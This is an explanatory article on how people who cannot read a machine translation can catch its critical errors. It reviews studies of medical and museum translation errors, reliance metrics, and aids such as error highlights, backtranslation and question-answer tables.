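# How people who cannot read a machine translation can be helped to catch its critical errors

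## What does it mean to rely on a translation you cannot read?

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. For much of its history, its main users were professionals, who corrected the output before anyone else relied on it. Free online tools, and later chatbots, opened it to the general public. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) describes how people now use uncorrected output in casual chats, but also in healthcare, migration and emergency services. These users often know little or nothing of one of the two languages. Mistranslations in such settings have led to arrests and life-threatening errors.

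A tourist who translates a foreign menu is a reader, who understands the translation but not the original, or source text. Someone who uses a translation app to write to a landlord abroad is a sender, who understands the source text but cannot read what the landlord will receive. Zouhar and Bojar (2019), in *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, call the sender's task "outbound translation", in which people have to produce text in a language they barely know and cannot check the result.

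Researchers have studied several situations in which the sender cannot read the translation. For *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Vilém Zouhar and colleagues asked English speakers to write messages in Czech or Estonian in an online-shopping setting. For *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues asked doctors whether they would give a Chinese translation of a hospital discharge instruction to a patient who reads only Chinese. The simplest situation is in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), by Ki, Duh and Carpuat. An English speaker who knows no Spanish wants to share official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and must mark the machine translation as either safe to share or needing review by someone bilingual.

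### What can be wrong with a translation

Translation researchers have long judged output on two scales. Adequacy is how well the translation keeps the meaning of the source text. Fluency is how well formed and natural the translation is in its own language. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working vocabulary for translation evaluators, uses "accuracy" for much the same thing as adequacy. It requires that nothing be added, deleted or changed, apart from differences the client has authorised.

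A translation can be passable English and still get the meaning wrong. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with machine translations and asked them to pick the photograph that matched each message. One message, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages"), was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct photograph showed a floor covered in characters, but the mistranslation suggested one of a wall of sticky notes.

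A reader can at least notice bad grammar, though Savoldi and colleagues point out that fluent output tends to look reliable whether or not it is. A sender can judge neither the grammar nor the reliability, because a garbled Spanish sentence looks much like a perfect one to someone who knows no Spanish.

Most translation errors, such as a clumsy synonym or odd word order, do little damage because they leave the message intact. A critical error changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) lists invented content, mismatched names or other entities, and reversed negations as typical forms. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) treat detecting critical errors as a yes-or-no task. Given a sentence and its translation, a model must label the pair "error" if the meaning has shifted or something important is missing, and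 "no error" if the translation is accurate or has only minor imperfections.

Whether a translation error is minor or critical depends on its consequences as well as on the language. In the hospital study, bilingual physicians rated each of 28 translated sentences twice, once for adequacy and once for clinical risk on a five-step scale from insignificant to life-threatening. They found 13 sentences inadequate but only nine that carried a moderate risk or worse, so at least four inadequate translations posed little danger to the patient. Ki and colleagues used sentences with planted errors, classed in advance as minor or critical by linguistic type, and asked five bilingual people which translations were safe to share. One "minor" error, a changed intensifier, ended up among the translations that needed review. Even these bilingual annotators agreed only moderately over the whole pool of 40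 sentences, and the researchers kept the 20 with the highest agreement for their experiment.

Developers usually test a translation system by comparing its output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. A sender has no reference. Quality estimation is the automatic scoring of a translation without one. A model takes in the source text and the translation, then produces a score or marks words as wrong. These models have mostly learned to predict general quality, and a long sentence that has lost a "not" may still be very good on average. Chopra and colleagues therefore treat the detection of critical errors as a separate problem.

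Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which users disliked having low-scoring translations withheld and preferred warnings and guidance. Automatic scores are also wrong too often to be the sole basis for withholding a translation. That leaves the sender to decide whether to use the translation, and the practical problem is what to show next to it.

### One mistranslation, four aids

Suppose a sender wants to translate the instruction "Do not take this medicine with alcohol." The machine returns "Tome este medicamento con alcohol", which means "Take this medicine with alcohol." This example is invented, but a lost negation is a standard kind of critical error. The Spanish is fluent, so a neighbour who reads it has no reason to suspect a mistake. An alert English speaker might notice that the word "no", which Spanish shares with English, is missing (a correct version would begin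 "No tome"), but would have no such cue in a Chinese translation. Mehandru and colleagues observe that related languages may offer cues of this kind.

Ki and colleagues compared four aids. For the invented sentence, each might produce something like this:

| Aid | Display if the aid works | Display if the aid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | The word "Tome" in the colour for a critical error | No colour, and the message "AI did not detect any errors" |
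| Model-written explanation | "The translation omits 'do not' and tells the patient to take the medicine with alcohol." | "The translation is accurate and reads naturally." |
| Backtranslation | "Take this medicine with alcohol." | "Do not take this medicine with alcohol." |
| Question-answer table | "Can you take this medicine with alcohol?" Source: "No." Backtranslation: "Yes." | "What should you not take with this medicine?" Source: "Alcohol." Backtranslation: "Alcohol." |

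Error highlights are coloured marks that a quality estimation model places on words it predicts are wrong, with colours for minor, major and critical errors. They appear on the Spanish text, so the sender can see that "Tome" has been marked as wrong but not what it means. Omissions are also hard to highlight, because the missing word isn't in the text.

A model-written explanation is a short assessment in plain English by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Ki and colleagues asked the model to evaluate the quality of the translation in fewer than three sentences, but not to say whether the sender should share the text.

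In backtranslation, a machine translates the Spanish back into English. The sender compares the result with the original English and looks for differences that matter. If the Spanish dropped a negation and the backtranslation happens to restore it, the two English sentences match and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

The question-answer table uses a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat had published shortly before as *AskQE* (2025). A language model writes questions about the source text and answers each one twice, from the source and from the backtranslation. In the experiment, answers appeared in orange if they were the same or nearly the same and in blue if they differed. Whether the answers reveal an error depends heavily on the question. Asking whether the medicine can be taken with alcohol exposes the error, but a question that already contains the word "not" can get the same answer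 from both texts.

Ki and colleagues sort the four aids into two groups. Highlights and explanations are explicit feedback because they give the sender an assessment of the translation, as a numerical quality score would. Backtranslation and question-answer tables are implicit feedback, which gives the sender material to compare and leaves the assessment to them. This distinction does not establish whether implicit feedback leads to better decisions.

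The grouping is slightly imprecise. A row of blue answers is close to a verdict, since the software has already done some of the comparing. An explanation can give a reason that the sender can partly check. For example, "omits 'do not'" at least points to two words in the English original. Backtranslation is the clearest case of implicit feedback, because nothing in it indicates whether the translation is good.

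### Relying on the translation and relying on the aid

In research on people and AI, reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Similarly, in the museum experiment, Xiao and colleagues found that visitors who were not bilingual often relied on flawed translations without assuming these were correct. They had no way to assess the output and nothing else to go on. A survey of trust in machine translation would therefore not measure how often people act on it.

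A sender with an aid can rely on two things, the translation and the aid. Relying on the translation means sending it, which Mehandru and colleagues measured by asking doctors whether they would give the text to the patient. Relying on the aid means letting its output determine what to do about the translation. In most research on AI advice, the two are the same because the AI's output is itself a recommendation, such as to grant or refuse a loan. A translation is not a recommendation, and the aid is separate software that can make its own mistakes.

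The difference between relying on a translation and relying on an aid that highlights its errors matters because a single act can involve too much of one and too little of the other. If the highlights correctly mark "Tome" as a critical error and the sender sends the instruction anyway, the sender has relied too much on the translation and too little on the aid. If the highlights wrongly mark an error in a good translation and the sender holds it back, the sender has relied too little on the translation and too much on the aid. A claim that an aid "reduces over-reliance" is hard to interpret until it is clear whether it refers to reliance on the translation or on the aid.

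Relying appropriately on translations means sending the good ones and holding back the bad. If senders have an aid to help them decide, they also need to follow it when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. That is hard for senders who cannot read the translation, because they cannot check the aid against it.

### How the studies keep score

In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, each participant judged 20 translations twice, first with only the English source and the Spanish output, then again with one of the aids. Both times they also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This design comes from older research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and must decide what to do with it. The first judgment is needed because someone who ends up agreeing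 with the advice may have held the same opinion all along.

The simplest measure is decision accuracy, the share of decisions that match the correct label:

decision accuracy = number of right decisions ÷ number of decisions

Here the "right" decision is to send a translation if the bilingual annotators judged it safe and to hold it back if they did not.

Confidence-weighted accuracy adds how sure the sender was. Mehandru and colleagues took the idea from psychology and educational testing and applied it to translation, and Ki and colleagues adopted their formula. Each right decision counts as plus the confidence divided by 5, each wrong one as minus the confidence divided by 5, and the score is the mean:

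confidence-weighted accuracy = sum of (± confidence ÷ 5) ÷ number of decisions

The result ranges from −1, for a sender who is always certain and wrong, to +1, for one who is always certain and right.

A sender who makes four decisions, three right at confidence 5, 3 and 2 and one wrong at confidence 5, has a decision accuracy of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The weighted contributions are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and −1.0, so the confident mistake cancels the confident success and the mean is 1.0 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Had the sender rated the wrong decision 1, the score would have been 0.45 with accuracy unchanged. Confident mistakes are penalized more because they are less likely to be caught. In a hospital, for example, a doctor with doubts may ask for an interpreter, but a doctor without them will not.

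Both research groups treat the weighted score as a measure of appropriate reliance, but it can rise when only confidence changes. A sender who got all four decisions right but rated their confidence in each as 1 would score only 0.20, less than the sender with the confident mistake. If a sender makes ten decisions at confidence 3 and gets seven right, the score is 0.24. Raising every rating to 5 without changing any decision increases the score to 0.40. An aid that merely reassures people can therefore improve their weighted score, provided that they are right more often than wrong. The score is best read alongside plain accuracy.

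A further set of measures tracks how the sender's decision changes after feedback. Ki and colleagues count a switch from right to wrong as over-reliance and a wrong decision that stays wrong as under-reliance. Everything else is appropriate reliance, whether the sender corrected a mistake or kept a decision that was right from the start. The share of appropriate reliance by definition equals accuracy after feedback. The other two shares add new information by dividing the remaining mistakes into those that arose after the feedback and those that were already there before it.

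Ki and colleagues credit this scheme to Schemmer and colleagues, whose original version is stricter. It counts over-reliance only when a person who was right follows wrong advice, and under-reliance only when a person who was wrong ignores right advice. It excludes cases in which the person and the advice agreed from the start, because these don't show whether the person relied on the advice. The stricter version is hard to apply to implicit feedback such as a backtranslation, which contains no advice to classify as right or wrong.

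The looser version can count people who followed the aid as under-relying on it. In the example of the invented medicine instruction, suppose a sender first judges the Spanish safe. The highlights miss the error, the screen shows a message that the AI detected no errors, and the sender still judges the translation safe. Ki and colleagues count this as under-reliance because a wrong decision stayed wrong, even though the sender did what the aid suggested. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and compares the competing definitions. Under the traditional definition, used in ten of the experiments, the same sequence of wrong decision, wrong advice and wrong decision is *over*-reliance. Under the definition of Schemmer and colleagues, used in another ten, it counts as neither. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on which measures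 to use. A high rate of under-reliance in the translation experiment may therefore include both people who ignored a good warning and people who followed the aid when it gave no warning.

### Two mistakes with the same price

A sender can make two kinds of error, accepting a bad translation (a miss) or holding back a good one (a false alarm). Decision accuracy and confidence-weighted accuracy count both errors equally. If two senders each judge 20 translations, and one's only errors are four misses while the other's are four false alarms, both have an accuracy of 0.80, and at equal confidence their weighted scores are also equal. The consequences for recipients can be very different, however. A false alarm over the medicine instruction causes a delay and perhaps a call to a bilingual friend, whereas a miss means the patient is told to take the medicine with alcohol.

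Accuracy also depends on the mix of translations. Ki and colleagues chose ten safe and ten unsafe ones, so a participant who approved everything would have scored 0.50. If two of 100 everyday messages contained a critical error, someone who approved everything would score 0.98 but send both dangerous messages. Ki and colleagues also report results separately for safe and unsafe translations, and the results for the unsafe ones show how many critical errors an aid helped people catch.

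## How often are translations dangerously wrong, and do people notice without help?

Many of the figures on harmful translation errors come from hospitals, where doctors write discharge instructions in English for patients who may read another language. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency-department instructions into Spanish and Chinese. Human translators turned the output back into English, and clinicians judged each of the 647 sentences for accuracy and potential harm. Google Translate got 92% of the sentences right in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could cause clinically significant harm.

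Some of the worst errors came from an ordinary-looking instruction to "Hold the kidney medicine" and speak to the kidney doctor first. In medical English, "hold" means to stop taking it for now. In the Spanish translation, this became an instruction to keep the medicine, and in the Chinese, to keep taking it. Clinicians rated both errors life-threatening.

A rate per sentence understates the risk to a patient, who receives a whole set of instructions, averaging about six and a half sentences. If harmful errors were spread randomly across sentences, about 14% of the Spanish sets and 41% of the Chinese sets would contain at least one. The true shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult texts.

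### Error rates in newer systems

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued in 2023 and 2024. The study used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a system built only for translation, partly because the hospital's informatics leaders feared that a large language model would invent content. Professional translators graded both versions of 148 sections, each roughly 30 to 80 words long, without knowing which version came from the machine. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

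| Language | Sections with an impactful error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions with an impactful error: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In one example, the translation omitted an instruction to take rescue medication. In another, it called a feeding tube a "test tube", so parents would have read "make sure the test tube is in the right place before each feeding". In a warning about what to watch for after surgery, "changes in sensation" was translated as "changes in poetry".

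The graders found impactful errors in 59% of the instructions that professionals translated into Chinese, which suggests that the graders applied a strict standard. The difference between the machine's and the professionals' error rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. In Spanish, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, while in Somali, the machine made an impactful error in nearly every section.

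Studies of large language models report lower error rates, mostly for widely spoken languages. In 2025, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. The review *Beyond translation* reports that for Russian, accuracy was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. That is well below the shares implied by the 2019 figures. Two of the 2019 researchers also worked on the newer study.

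The evidence for Spanish is the most reassuring. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), physicians and medical interpreters checked 100 instructions translated by the language model Claude Sonnet and judged the translations accurate. In a trial with patients, *Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), a Spanish-speaking physician found a clinically significant error in one of 43 translations by Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model had translated "driving" as "conducción", which can also mean the conduction of heat or electricity. One error in 43 is 2.3%, but with so few translations the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

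For Chinese, the studies disagree. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compared Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o with professionals on 53 instructions in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. The frequency of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between the machines and the professionals, and both machines came within half a point of the professionals on a five-point scale of error severity. Martos and colleagues set a stricter limit of 0.2 points, but that does not explain the disagreement, because the gap they found for Chinese was 0.91 points and would have failed the half-point limit too. The cause must be something else, such as the translation system, the texts or the graders.

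Machine translation does worse in less widely used languages. Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) describes a test on 20 standard instructions for children's conditions. In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations had clinically significant errors, compared with 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of professionals'. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Translators found no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 and five by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, but they judged only four short instructions.

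The choice of model also matters. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, published in August 2026, experts rated translations of five reports without knowing which model had produced each one. They rated Gemini highest and ChatGPT lowest. The model versions these studies name date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably make fewer errors, but they may still be unreliable for a language like Somali, where the older system failed almost completely.

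Legal translation carries similar risks, since a small shift in meaning can change someone's rights or obligations. Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*, lists inconsistent terminology, omissions and invented information among the recurring problems. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) cites a *Haaretz* report that Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in October 2017 because Facebook had mistranslated a post. According to the *Haaretz* headline, Facebook had translated "Good morning" as "Attack them". "Attack them" is well formed and easy to understand, so its wording gave the police no reason to suspect a mistake.

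### Who noticed the errors in the museum

The museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows how much people notice when the stakes are low and the texts are short. Visitors played a game in which they had to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum. They worked from four messages, each in Spanish with an English translation. The first and last translations were accurate, and the middle two contained errors. For each message, visitors judged the translation correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs showed the place, and rated their confidence. Then they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

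Each visitor saw one of three types of error, assigned at random. Some got a fluency error that did not affect the choice of photograph, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree". Others got an adequacy error that still pointed to the right photograph, such as "Take it to the third floor" for "Subí al tercer piso" ("I went up to the third floor"). The third group got adequacy errors that pointed to the wrong photograph. For example, "Había varias pantallas chicas" ("There were several small screens") became "There were several girls in glasses", and the wrong photograph showed an audience watching a girl with glasses on a large screen.

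The researchers also used the girls in glasses example as a harmless error, by pairing the sentence with different photographs. So a mistranslation of the same words could mislead one visitor and make no difference to another, depending on the decision each had to make.

Of the 452 participants, 36 reported high proficiency in Spanish, 353 some and 63 none. Those with high proficiency noticed all three types of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but neither type of adequacy error. Those with no Spanish did not rate any of the flawed translations significantly lower than the accurate ones. They missed even the fluency errors, which English speakers with no other language had spotted when the researchers tested their materials. The result for participants with no Spanish is tentative, because the 63 people were spread over three groups of about 21, too few to detect a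 modest difference.

Misleading translations led to worse decisions. Xiao and colleagues estimated an effect of −2.18 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of choosing the right photograph were about a ninth of those with an accurate translation. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right only about 50% of the time. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish did equally well whatever the error, so the misleading translations harmed those with little or no Spanish.

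Visitors were not significantly less confident when the translation was wrong, though their confidence rose with their proficiency in Spanish. If the same is true of senders, one who plans to ask for help "if it feels doubtful" could not rely much on that feeling.

Xiao and colleagues found that people who did not know Spanish often relied on translations they could not assess. The study's design partly forced this reliance, because the museum visitors who took part had to choose one of the photographs and could not decline, ask a Spanish speaker or request another translation. Outside the museum, a sender can hold a message back, but has even less information for judging the translation than the visitors, who were readers. Ki and colleagues measured whether people knew when to hold a message back, before showing them any aid.

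### Why fluent translations mislead

In 2018, Martindale and Carpuat found signs that people react more to a translation's fluency than to its accuracy. They showed 89 people in the United States five news passages machine-translated into English, without the originals. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and could revise their ratings. Everyone saw the same passages except the fourth, which was good, disfluent or misleading (fluent but wrong).

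Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent passage and recovered with the next good one. Trust hardly changed after the misleading passage, and the small change did not differ significantly from that in the group that saw another good translation. Even seeing the human translation did not reduce trust in the misleading one.

This was a pilot study with one example of each kind of error. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have realised they had been misled. The disfluent passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive participants got a simple question about it wrong, which may partly explain why trust fell. Misleading output was rare in the systems of the time. Of 43,911 machine-translated segments from a 2016 research competition, 434 (about 1%) were fluent but inadequate.

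People do react to errors of meaning when the errors have consequences for them. Museum visitors learned after each choice whether they had been right, and those who saw misleading translations were slightly less willing to use the tool again than those who saw harmless errors of meaning (2.90 against 3.00 on a five-point scale). Most people who send a translated message never get such feedback, or get it only after the message has caused harm.

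Fluency is also becoming a less useful clue because so much output is now fluent. In the 2026 comparison of ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate with professionals, the professional interpreters who graded the texts often mistook machine translations for human ones. Biel describes an "illusion of quality" that makes inaccuracies harder to detect, even for trained legal translators.

An obvious remedy is to show people the original and the result together, in a language they can read. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers. The display resembled a backtranslation, in which a system translates a text into another language and back. It showed an English source text, a Chinese version and a final English version. Participants could read both English texts but not the Chinese,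 and the researchers excluded two people who reported knowing Chinese.

However, the researchers had prepared two versions of the final English texts in advance instead of using real translations. ChatGPT-4 wrote one as an easy-to-read paraphrase that dropped much of the content, and a researcher then restored some of that content to make a second, more faithful version. Half of the experiment used simple stories with sentences of about 15 words, and the other half used passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with sentences of about 72 words.

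For the simple stories, participants preferred the faithful version, rating its quality at 5.85 out of 7 against 5.27 for the paraphrase. For the *Meditations*, the ratings were almost the same, at 5.23 and 5.21. Yet the two versions of the *Meditations* differed greatly in how much of the source they kept. Mao and colleagues measured overlap as the proportion of all the different content words in the source and output that appear in both. It was 0.45 for the faithful version and 0.14 for the paraphrase. Synonyms will account for some of that gap, since they lower the overlap without losing meaning, but a separate measure of similarity in meaning also favoured the faithful version.

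So people can have all the evidence on screen, in their own language, and still give a rating that does not reflect it. Some participants may have noticed the omissions but valued the easier prose more, since they were rating "overall quality" and nobody had asked them to look for harmful changes. The experiment also used only two texts at each level of difficulty, and the researchers collected ratings for the two versions in separate periods instead of randomly assigning participants to one or the other. The result is best taken as a warning about long and difficult texts, such as contracts or consent forms, where comparison takes the most effort.

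### What people try on their own

People who chat through machine translation also use fluency as a rule of thumb for its overall quality, according to Xiao and colleagues, who cite an earlier study of such chats, *Understanding and Being Understood* by Robertson and Díaz (2022). Readers can catch garbled output this way, but not a fluent error such as "Attack them". Senders cannot use fluency at all, because they cannot read the translation.

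Another strategy is to compare the translation with the original. Museum visitors who saw misleading translations were more likely to report doing this, perhaps because losing points made them suspicious. But those without good Spanish still chose the wrong photograph more often. They could look for familiar words, but an English speaker who doesn't know Spanish is unlikely to guess that "pantallas" means "screens".

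Some users test the tool first. In January 2025 the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) added a translation feature powered by large language models after a sudden influx of English-speaking users. Sui He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, analysed 6,723 comments on the platform's announcements. Many users tested the feature in the comments, typically with internet slang, abbreviations, isolated words or coded text, and were delighted when the feature handled these. Few tested it with ordinary language. Of the 3,045 comments that expressed an opinion, 78% were positive.

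Such tests are entertaining, but users learn little from them about the errors that matter most to a sender. A system can decode an obscure abbreviation and still drop a "not" from a plain sentence about medicine. Sui He warns that such testing could lead users to accept the output uncritically. However, the comments come from the first days after the launch and do not show how people used the feature later or whether they noticed its mistakes.

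Senders can still check their own writing without any aid. In the 2019 hospital study, 44 sentences contained spelling or grammar anomalies, and a quarter of these produced a potentially harmful error in Chinese, compared with 8% of all sentences. One doctor had typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and Google Translate translated this literally, as a spot on the patient's back. An English reader would hardly notice the typo. Khoong and colleagues advise clinicians to watch their spelling and to avoid jargon, colloquial phrases and complicated grammar, although they did not test how many errors this would prevent. The advice about jargon covers "Hold the kidney medicine", where "hold" has a special medical sense, but a doctor who uses the word that way every day may not notice that it is jargon.

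## What do error highlights tell someone who cannot read the highlighted words?

"Hold the kidney medicine" was mistranslated because of the word "hold", and a doctor who knew this could have written "stop taking" instead. Error highlights locate mistakes at the word level, but they usually appear on the translation, which the sender cannot read.

### How a model decides which words to colour

The highlights Ki and colleagues showed senders came from xCOMET-XXL, an openly available quality estimation model with 10.7 billion parameters. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (*xCOMET*, 2023) built it on a multilingual language model. It outputs only labels and scores, not text as a chatbot does.

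The model takes the source text and the translation together. The software splits the translation into subwords, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model gives each subword one of four labels: OK, minor, major or critical. Neighbouring subwords with error labels form one span, which takes the most severe label among them. Another part of the model estimates the quality of the whole sentence from 0 to 1.

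The spans also produce a score of their own. A minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 10, and a total penalty of 25 or more gives a score of zero:

span score = (25 − penalty) ÷ 25

If the model labels "Tome" in the medicine instruction as critical and everything else as OK, the penalty is 10 and the span score is 0.6. Ten minor errors would give the same score, so a reader who saw only that number could not tell a dangerous instruction from a clumsy one. The final sentence score combines the span score with the model's direct estimate of quality. Mehandru and colleagues found that quality labels for whole sentences did less than backtranslation to help doctors catch critical errors.

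xCOMET learned from human judgments in stages. It began with about a million translations in 36 language pairs, each with a human rating of overall quality. Then came about 176,000 examples in 14 language pairs with errors marked word by word. At the core of this second collection are annotations by professional translators, who highlight the faulty words and grade each error by severity.

Critical errors were scarce in these annotations, so Guerreiro and colleagues created some for the training data. They replaced translations with unrelated sentences, sometimes on a similar subject, or repeated a few words up to ten times. These errors are very different from a dropped "not", but the training data also included a diagnostic set of translations with smaller, deliberate changes. In their own stress tests, the model caught the vast majority of critical errors confined to a few words.

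Omissions are so hard to highlight that WMT26 (2026), the latest of the annual competitions at the Conference on Machine Translation, asks participants to report them in a separate field. A red "Tome" is therefore a good result for the medicine instruction, because the verb is correct and the model has to mark it for a word missing beside it.

### How many errors get marked

Precision is the share of a model's marks that fall on real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it marks. F1 combines the two into one figure that is low if either is low.

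*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' marks in the 2025 competition with those of human annotators, character by character, in 16 language pairs. The best system, Google's GemSpanEval, had an average F1 of 13.5%, and xCOMET-XXL had 12.6%. A second human annotator scored 47.5% against the first on the 14 pairs with two sets of annotations.

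In most language pairs, xCOMET also had a human reference translation, which a sender does not have. For English to Italian, where the organisers provided no reference, xCOMET-XXL had a precision of 23% and a recall of only 5%. In Egyptian Arabic, annotators often marked an entire passage as wrong because the system had produced Modern Standard Arabic. The second annotator's recall was 76%, and xCOMET-XXL's was 18%. An English-speaking sender could not notice the wrong variety of Arabic.

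*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) points out that the competition's scoring gives long errors more weight than short ones. This suits critical errors poorly, because they may be a single word. The paper rescored the results for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese so that every error counted equally, and scores remained low. The large language model Qwen3 235b came first with an F1 of 22.4%, and xCOMET-XXL reached 18.3%.

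Human annotators also miss errors, so some apparent false alarms in the competition may be real translation errors. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, asked three professional linguists to mark errors independently in 600 English–Russian translations. They treated two of the linguists as the standard and compared everyone else with them, including the third linguist. Against this standard, the competition's annotators had found 12% of the errors. When Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 competition annotations as examples, its F1 fell to 37.0%, from 39.3% without examples.

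They then used what they had learned to build ORBIT, two highlighters based on recent large language models. One sends a single request to GPT-5.4, and the other combines highlights from three models.

| English–Russian | Errors found | Severe errors found | Marks that matched an expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 18% | 34% | 36% |
| Third expert | 47% | 65% | 44% |
| ORBIT, one request | 52% | 75% | 46% |
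| ORBIT, three models | 60% | 82% | 46% |

In Ki and colleagues' experiment, highlights were the only aid that did not significantly improve decisions. The highlights came from xCOMET, which performs far worse than the best highlighters, so a better model might have helped more. The best highlighters now match a human expert at about a twentieth of the cost.

The figures for ORBIT should still be read with caution. Popov and colleagues counted two marks as a match if they overlapped by even one character, a rule that Perrella and colleagues found favours models with long marks. "Severe" covers the top two of five severity levels, so the table does not show how many critical errors each model would catch. Even the best version missed nearly a fifth of the severe errors, and more than half of its marks matched nothing the experts marked.

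### A red word in an unknown language

A bilingual person who sees "Tome" in red can realise that the negation is missing and correct it, or ignore the mark if the word is fine. A sender who knows no Spanish can do neither. They can use only the number and colours of the marks, which amount to little more than a rating of the whole sentence.

The translations in the experiment by Ki and colleagues had an average of 1.43 marked spans each, though half were safe to share. A mark can correctly identify a minor flaw, such as a clumsy synonym, that is no reason to hold a message back. The sender has to rely on the colour to tell whether a marked error is serious. Ki and colleagues did not show participants how confident the model was in each mark, so a low-confidence red mark looked the same as a near-certain one.

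A translation with no highlights is even harder to interpret. The message "AI did not detect any errors" can be true even when the translation contains a critical error. When a system marks nothing, the WMT26 organisers automatically count this as a prediction that the translation is error-free, but they can then check that prediction against human annotations. A sender who cannot read the translation may send it without any check.

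How much a reader should trust a message with no highlights depends on how many errors the highlighter misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages contain one severe error each, and that the highlighter wrongly marks a fifth of the 900 good messages. If it catches a third of the severe errors, about the share xCOMET-XXL caught in Russian, 67 bad messages and 720 good ones remain unmarked. An unmarked message then has an 8.5% chance of being bad, barely below the 10% chance without any highlighter. If the highlighter catches 82% of the severe errors, as the best version of ORBIT did, only 18 bad messages remain unmarked and the chance falls to 2.4%.

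The marks would also mislead in this example, because even with the better highlighter, only 82 of the 262 marked messages would contain a severe error. These proportions depend on the assumed rates, but good translations usually outnumber bad ones in widely spoken languages. Perrella and colleagues found no annotated errors in 77% of the competition's 2024 English–Spanish translations.

### Moving the marks to the source text

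One remedy is to highlight errors in the text the sender can read. Word alignment software pairs the words of a sentence with their counterparts in the translation, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meanings. If a quality estimation model marks a Spanish word as wrong, the software finds the English word it came from, and the display colours that word instead.

For "Hold the kidney medicine", the model would mark the Spanish verb meaning "keep", and the aligner would trace it back to "Hold". The doctor would still not know what the Spanish meant, but could rephrase the instruction and translate it again.

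This works only if both models are right. If the quality estimation model finds 75% of severe errors and the aligner traces 90% of those to the correct English word, the right word is highlighted for about 68% of severe errors. The true figure may be lower, because this calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. An aligner matches words by meaning, so a mistranslated word is likely to be among the hardest to match.

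A mark can also be unhelpful when the alignment is correct. In the medicine instruction, "Tome" corresponds to "take", so "take" would turn red while "not" stayed unmarked. The sender might then replace "take" with "swallow", and the translation might lose the negation again. In a 2021 experiment, Zouhar and colleagues showed senders marks on the source text, with weak results.

*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) presents a method that looks for the phrases that make two sentences differ in meaning and highlights them in both, so that a bilingual reader can compare them directly. In one example, it highlights "national anthem" in the English text and "chant patriotique" (patriotic song) in the French, which both describe the same song.

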